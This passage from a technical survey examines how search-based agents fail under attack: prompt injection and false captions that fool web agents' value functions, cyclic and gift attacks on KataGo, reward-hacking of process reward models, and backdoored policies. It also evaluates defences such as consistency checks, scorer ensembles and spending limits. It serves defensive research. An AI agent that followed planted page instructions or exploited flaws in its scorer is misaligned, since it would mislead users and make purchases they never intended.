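| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Search makes the gap between average and worst case more serious, although Shihab and Afrin did not attack a running search. If 4% of cells remain unfixed and a search scores 20 candidates that fall into cells at random, at least one lands in an unfixed cell 56% of the time. The search then favours that candidate because its score is too high.

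A worst-case guarantee requires a measure of distance between attacks. If no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$, every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon + Lr$. With rough values from the Qwen archive, this bound is 0.48 when the tests cover the 20 strongest cells and 0.02 when they cover all 25. Neither figure is a guarantee, because the true $L$ may exceed the largest value observed, and the 25 cells don't cover everything an attacker could write.

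### What a sound test should report

For a search agent, researchers should run the same tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No attack | Ordinary performance, and how often the agent meets the attacker's goal by accident |
| Attack on the policy model only | How many harmful proposals an accurate value function stops |
| Attack on the value function only | Whether false scores are enough by themselves |
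| Attack on both | The usual threat, since both normally read the same page |

Each condition should include an agent without search and searches of several depths and widths. A search of depth 1 cannot show whether evidence from later pages corrects a false score, and varying the width shows how much of the harm comes from proposing more actions. The researchers should also save every proposal and score so they can tell whether an attack failed because the policy model never proposed the harmful action or because the value function ranked it too low.

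The attacker should be able to revise the attack for each setting. An attack tuned against a shallow search may fail against a deep one only because nobody retuned it, which is probably part of why the passing trick in Go failed against deeper search. Evaluators should count crashed runs separately, since a crash can look like a successful defence. *PACE* drops a result from its main table when more than 5% of the runs fail for technical reasons.

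Four conditions, three depths and two widths make 24 combinations and 276 possible pairs, some of which will differ by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models in 45 pairs, so it lowers its threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0011. Naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory preserves more statistical power.

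Researchers should choose the number of tasks based on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 7 percentage points with a paired comparison, they need about 230 tasks if the two agents' outcomes differ on 15% of them, and about 390 if they differ on 25%.

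## Defences and how they hold up

A defender can clean the input before the agent reads it, train the value function to resist false content, change how the search uses value estimates, or check an action before the agent carries it out. Go provides the best tests, because researchers there attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries. The evidence for web agents is weaker. Wu and colleagues tried several defences, but only on an agent without search, so their results are indirect evidence about how to protect a value function.

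### Cleaning the input

These tests used GPT-4o and the captioner attack, which succeeded in 31% of trials without a defence. Wu and colleagues first added a system prompt that told the model to rely on the screenshot over the text when the two disagreed, and to ignore planted instructions. This did not help, and neither did a stricter prompt that told the model to stop at once if it detected a disagreement or a planted instruction. Presumably the model seldom detected either, since it could easily have stopped.

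They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the agent read it, hoping to weaken wording designed to distract the model. The attack success rate fell to 27.5%. If the test covered all 200 tasks, that is seven fewer successful attacks, which could easily be due to chance. A faithful paraphrase also preserves false information, such as a false price. Paraphrasing might work better against attacks that depend on exact wording, such as the token sequences that inflate reasoning scores.

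A consistency check worked much better. It has GPT-4o caption each picture on the page separately, and replaces the existing text if the two conflict. This brought the ASR close to zero. The check is expensive because it captions every picture, and 70% of the pages in the evaluation had more than ten. An attacker can also alter the picture to target GPT-4o instead of the captioner. The CLIP attack made GPT-4o produce false captions 38% of the time, so Wu and colleagues give this as the upper bound on the attack's success against the check. The true figure is probably lower, since the same attack succeeded in 19% of trials on an agent that relied on GPT-4o's own captions. A better attack on pictures could exceed both figures.

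A model's training may give it some resistance. The captioner attack succeeded less than half as often against GPT-4o as against GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritise instructions from its developer and user over text it encounters during a task. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show whether that training explains the difference.

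Applying these defences to a search agent creates new problems. A search that scores 20 pages with ten pictures each would need 200 extra captions. If the value function marks down any page with suspicious text, anyone who can post a review on an honest rival's listing could plant an obvious instruction there and make the search drop the listing.

### Keeping untrusted content from the value function

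If false content reaches the agent anyway, the defender can still try to keep it from the value function. In Wu and colleagues' search experiments, giving the value function a true caption kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 26% instead of 38%. A real agent has no true caption to use, so it has to leave out the picture or the text, which gives the value function less information about the page.

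Without the seller's photograph and description, the value function in the red Toyota example may still have the web address, category, and price. These show that the agent has reached a car listing in the right price range, but not that the car is red. It also isn't obvious which content to distrust. The seller enters both the price and the mileage. On a site with a checkout, the buyer pays the listed price, so the seller is bound by it, but nothing binds the seller to the stated mileage.

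As a compromise, a separate model could read the listing and fill in a form, with a number for the price and a colour from a fixed list. The value function would receive only the form. The seller could still lie about the colour, but could no longer address the value function directly, because the form would have no field for a sentence such as "this page completes the task". The form would need the right fields for each request, and these are hard to choose for open-ended tasks such as finding a post with a sarcastic tone. Wu and colleagues did not test a design like this, so how much it would help is unknown.

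### Training KataGo on the cyclic attack

Training the scorer on attacks avoids this loss of information, because the scorer still receives its full input. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a loop of KataGo's stones. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. KataGo's value network learns to predict who wins, so each of these games trains it on the outcome of a type of position it used to misjudge. But the priors are trained on the same games, so the tests that follow don't show how much the value estimates improved on their own.

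The retrained program stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary, but by May 2023 a fine-tuned version of that adversary was winning 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks and against two defended programs of their own, one that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence and one that used a different kind of neural network. The table's last column compares the adversary's training computation with the defended program's.

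| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
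| | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Another cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which does not involve loops, relies on superko, Go's rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but superko forbids that here. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is a serious loss for KataGo. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids. A person would not offer the stones, because the sacrifice would gain nothing even without the rule.

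Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to exploit loops. It works less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches heavily, but 512 visits is well above the 64 at which they consider this network superhuman. Training on known cyclic positions evidently left at least one unrelated weakness, and there is no reason to think it is the only one.

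In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to its training data. But another fine-tuned cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. This adversary forms larger, more oblong loops than the original cyclic attack did.

The 9% in the table overstates the computation needed for this last attack, because 3,378 of the adversary's 3,671 GPU-days were spent on the earlier adversary it started from. The fine-tuning itself took about 290 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the defended network. Someone who already has a working attack can update it with little computation when a new version of KataGo comes out. These results stop at May 2024, and later networks may do better.

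### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added new positions only as people found them. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim until its win rate stopped improving. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the new victim.

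Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. But the last adversary beat the last victim in most games at 4,096 visits. All the adversaries exploited loops, varying the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person, who can capture the weak group inside the loop every time. The victims seem to have learned each version of the attack without learning the general idea.

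The last adversary inherited everything its predecessors had learned from the earlier victims, an advantage an outside attacker would lack. To test the defence more realistically, the researchers trained two adversaries against the final victim alone. Both won most games at 512 visits, but one won only 4% at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving, and the other also failed against deeper search. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection against outside attackers, which is the most encouraging result among the Go defences.

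The defence weakened the network in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits. The defence also took a lot of computation to train. Tseng and colleagues count 28,296 GPU-days for the final victim, of which 21,681 went into KataGo's original training, leaving about 6,600 for the nine rounds. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them. The last adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, which is 26% of the defender's total if KataGo's original training is included, but more than the added defence took on its own.

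Defending against a known attack takes few resources, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding new attacks might make this approach work. They also suggest continually updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, because an adversary can train against a fixed program indefinitely.

### Replacing the network

KataGo's developer had also suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

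A Go agent that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network still lost 78% of its games to a fine-tuned cyclic adversary when searching with 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Amateurs beat the original adversary, so its general playing strength can't explain those losses. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although the transformer had just 16 layers and a much deeper one might behave differently.

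The 467% in the table is high because the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train and the adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days for the original cyclic attack, so it does not mean that transformers take a lot of compute to attack. Fine-tuning took about 410 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays its equal may never see a loop attacked. They suggest methods that train against a varied population of opponents, but they did not try one.

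### Adversarial training for process reward models

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to models that score reasoning steps. A generator takes a correct step of a mathematical solution and rewrites it to contain an error. The PRM judges whether the rewritten step is correct. The generator's reward is

$$r_G=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it}\\ 0 & \text{if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it}\\ -1 & \text{if the step is still correct}\end{cases}$$

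while the PRM gets $+1$ for a correct judgment and $-1$ for an incorrect one. Both start from the same language model with 8 billion parameters and take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM does not forget old errors. In one example, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces of a die and later took a plain average of probabilities where the problem called for a weighted one.

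This depends on knowing whether a rewritten step is wrong. An algorithm checks this by comparing details such as numbers, names and the order of operations with a reference solution. It could label an unusual but correct step as an error. The generator would then earn a point for writing the step, and the PRM would lose one for judging it correctly. Enough of these mistakes would train the PRM to reject unfamiliar but valid reasoning.

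Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by having it guide four other language models, which could sample up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems. However, averaging the individual scores in their table gives smaller gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. One of the competitor's printed averages is 72.6, although the five scores it summarises average 79.9. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new PRM was slightly worse on average. The improvement is on less familiar problems, where a defence against new errors should help.

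These main results show better guidance on ordinary solutions and do not include a new attack on the finished PRM. After the experience with Go, that is the test that matters most. There are also reasons to expect an attack to succeed. The generator maximises

$$U'_G = U_G - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta_0}) + c_H H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $U_G$ is its expected reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the way it currently writes steps, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the way it wrote them before training. The KL term penalises moving far from the original style, and the entropy $H$ rewards variety. The constants $\tau$ and $c_H$ set the weights of the two terms. These terms stabilise training, but they also keep the generator writing fairly ordinary mathematics. It would hardly ever produce the sequences of 100 optimised tokens that Tiwari and colleagues used to inflate a PRM's scores, so the PRM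 gets no practice against them.

Within ordinary mathematics, the PRM is also known to accept steps that use a theorem where its conditions don't hold, such as applying the alternating series test to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect this is because their generator rarely writes such errors. Increasing the generator's size helped more than increasing the PRM's, which fits the idea that the PRM learns to catch only errors the generator can produce.

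One experiment comes closer to an attack. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model with the PRM's scores as its reward, which can reward the model for exploiting errors in the scores. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, so it did not simply learn to exploit those errors, as a much smaller model did when Tiwari and colleagues trained it against other PRMs. But training with the competing PRM also raised accuracy, to 83.0%, so the absence of a collapse is not evidence that adversarial training made the PRM robust.

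### Averaging over different views of a position

A defender who can't make the value function reliable can limit how much the search depends on any one of its mistakes. Lan and colleagues tried this for the added stones in Go, because KataGo's network relies too heavily on the most recent moves. Their defence shows the network the same board twice, once with the record as it stands and once with two earlier moves shifted to the end, and averages the two sets of priors:

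$$p_r(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)+p(a\mid \bar s)}{2}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the position with the reordered record. The method applies only if the new order is legal.

When the network played without search, averaging reduced the success rate of the one-stone policy attack from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. In a sample of 19 games, these reductions amount to five and two fewer successes, respectively. Against KataGo with 25 simulations and no averaging, the same attacks succeeded more often, at 79% and 100%, even though running 25 simulations takes far more computation than evaluating a position twice.

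The same method could average value estimates, but Lan and colleagues tested it only on priors, outside a search. Averaging removes errors that depend on the order of the moves. Errors caused by the extra stones themselves remain, because the stones are on the board in both versions, as a loop would be.

### Combining several scorers

A search can also combine the scores of several value functions. For example, if five of them score each page on a classifieds site, the search can subtract the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean. This is a simple way to lower a page's value estimate when the scorers disagree.

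| Page | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's van, one scorer fooled | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attacker's van, all fooled | 0.95 five times | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest Toyota, no errors | 0.6 five times | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Honest Toyota, one scorer too low | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

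Any of the three rules stops an attack that fools one scorer, but none stops an attack that fools all five. Pessimism also lets a single low score halve the honest listing's value, so an attacker who can't raise their own score could instead make one scorer underrate a rival.

For random errors, the benefit depends on how strongly the scorers' mistakes go together. If each of $K$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

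$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 23%, and adding more can't reduce it by more than 29%. The 20 judgments that Koh and colleagues average for each page all come from the same model reading the same prompt. Averaging them reduces random variation between answers but doesn't correct for a false claim that consistently misleads the model.

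Results in Go suggest that strong scorers share important errors. Tseng and colleagues list five other programs that lose to the cyclic attack, and their own transformer has the same weakness even though it is a different kind of network. A program that combined all of these would probably still misjudge loops. Disagreement between scorers can also help find examples for adversarial training, and Juneja and colleagues cite work that uses it this way for models that score whole answers. But it can't reveal an error that all the scorers make.

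### Limiting a single estimate, and searching more

In Koh and colleagues' web search, one high score can end the search, so a modest defence would be to score a few more pages after a score reaches the threshold. Limiting how many of the 20 scorings can go to pages behind one listing would keep a seller's other pages from using up the budget. These limits work against isolated false scores, but they would not stop a listing that scores 0.95 every time the agent reads it, because it would still have the highest score at the end.

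Limits on outlying value estimates can also suppress accurate ones. When KataGo's search finally finds that its loop of stones can be captured, a few accurate estimates contradict many false ones, so a rule that discards outliers would discard the accurate estimates.

The simplest defence is to give the agent more visits. In Tseng and colleagues' results, each doubling of visits from 4,096 to 65,536 cut the odds of winning by about a third for the cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 KataGo, a fifth for the one trained against the May 2024 network, and a sixth for the last adversary from the nine rounds. For the original adversary against undefended KataGo, each doubling cut the odds by about a fifth. So although retraining made the attacks harder to find, it didn't consistently make extra search better at correcting the errors that remained.

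How the search spends its visits can matter more than their number. When Tamassia and Böhmer moved the gaps in their maze's walls to the opposite sides, standard AlphaZero search failed even with the larger budgets they tried. A modified search solved the maze with a small budget. It drops the exploration bonus, keeps part of the tree from the previous move, and rules out any action that returns to a state already on the path. The ban on loops mattered most. Without it, the modified search did almost as badly as if it had learned nothing, whatever its budget, because it kept bumping into the same wall.

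This corrects errors that the search can disprove by looking at new states. The agent faced no attacker and planned with an accurate model of the changed maze. If an attacker's text inflated the score of every page behind a listing, new pages would only repeat the error, and a search without an exploration bonus would follow the false scores even more closely. Banning loops could still help a web agent when a seller's pages link to each other in a circle. If the ban only catches exact repeats, the seller could get around it by adding a visitor counter that changes on each visit. For continuous states, Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating any two states within a set distance as the same, which would make that trick harder.

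### Using search to find and avoid backdoors

Tree search can also be a defence when its value estimates are sound. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses it against backdoored policies. For example, someone might download a policy that controls a simulated humanoid, which has to run past an opponent. The humanoid plays well until the opponent performs a certain sequence of movements, and then it falls over. The defender can't inspect the policy's parameters but can run the policy in a simulator.

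Before deployment, the defender takes the opponent's role and searches for movements that make the agent fail. The backup rule is

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $r_t^{(-)}$ is the agent's reward with its sign reversed and $a_t$ is the opponent's action. The maximum suits this task, since a trigger is one rare sequence among many harmless ones and an average would bury it. The search found at least one working trigger in 99.7% of runs for the humanoid and 94.6% for a four-legged "ant". PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second policy to look for triggers, managed 60.9% and 59.5% with the same number of episodes. Random movements did nearly as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant, at 58.6%, so the triggers there were not very well hidden. On policies without a backdoor, the search reported no triggers.

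During deployment, Chen and colleagues compare the opponent's movements with the triggers they have found. If the movements are close to a trigger, they run a short search over variations of the policy's next action, with 500 simulated futures of four steps each, and use the best variation. In the humanoid contest, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than avoiding the trigger. Running the same planner on the clean agent would show how much planning alone contributes. For the ant, the win rate was 31.3%, below the 40.3% of PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy.

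The method assumes that its value estimates are uncorrupted. They come from simulator rewards, so there is no trained value network for an attacker to corrupt. The method therefore protects an agent with a bad policy and good value estimates, the same combination in which search helped Wu and colleagues' web agent. If a world model like the one Riaño and colleagues backdoored replaced the simulator, the planner could prefer the action the attacker wants.

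The attackers in the main experiments did not design their triggers with this defence in mind. An attacker who did could delay the harm until after the four steps the planner looks ahead. Looking further ahead brought little extra benefit in the humanoid contest, but the triggers there caused harm quickly. An attacker could also choose a kind of harm the reward does not measure. Chen and colleagues let the defender define other signs of failure for the search to look for, but the defender has to anticipate them.

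### Checking the action

A check just before the agent acts can prevent harm even when the value estimates are wrong. In Go, the rule against passing too early completely stopped the passing attack without correcting KataGo's value estimates, but it gave no protection against the cyclic attack.

A web agent's rules might forbid purchases above $2,000 and require the user's approval for all others. That approval is useful only if the user sees information the attacker has not distorted. If a false caption makes the agent misidentify a van as a red Toyota, and the approval request reads "Buy the red Toyota for $1,900?", the user will probably agree. The request should show the actual listing and the total from the site's checkout page instead of the agent's summary.

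An automatic check helps more when its mistakes are independent of the value function's. Suppose an attack gets a harmful action through the search in 38% of runs, and a checker misses a quarter of harmful actions. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the attack succeeds in about 10% of runs. If the checker reads the same false caption as the value function and makes the same mistakes, the rate stays near 38%. A second language model looking at the same screenshot is therefore a weaker safeguard than a fixed spending limit.

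If a search agent explores on the live site, a check on its final choice comes too late. Asking the user about each of up to 95 candidate actions would be impractical. The agent could block irreversible actions during the search and ask for approval only at the end, before carrying one out. It would then have to choose that action without seeing its result, and a task with several irreversible steps would need a new search after each one.

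Some of Wu and colleagues' attack goals require only that the agent's answer contain a false statement, and requiring approval before purchases does not catch this. To catch it, the agent would have to show the source of each fact in its answer, so that the user could tell a seller's claim from the site's own data.
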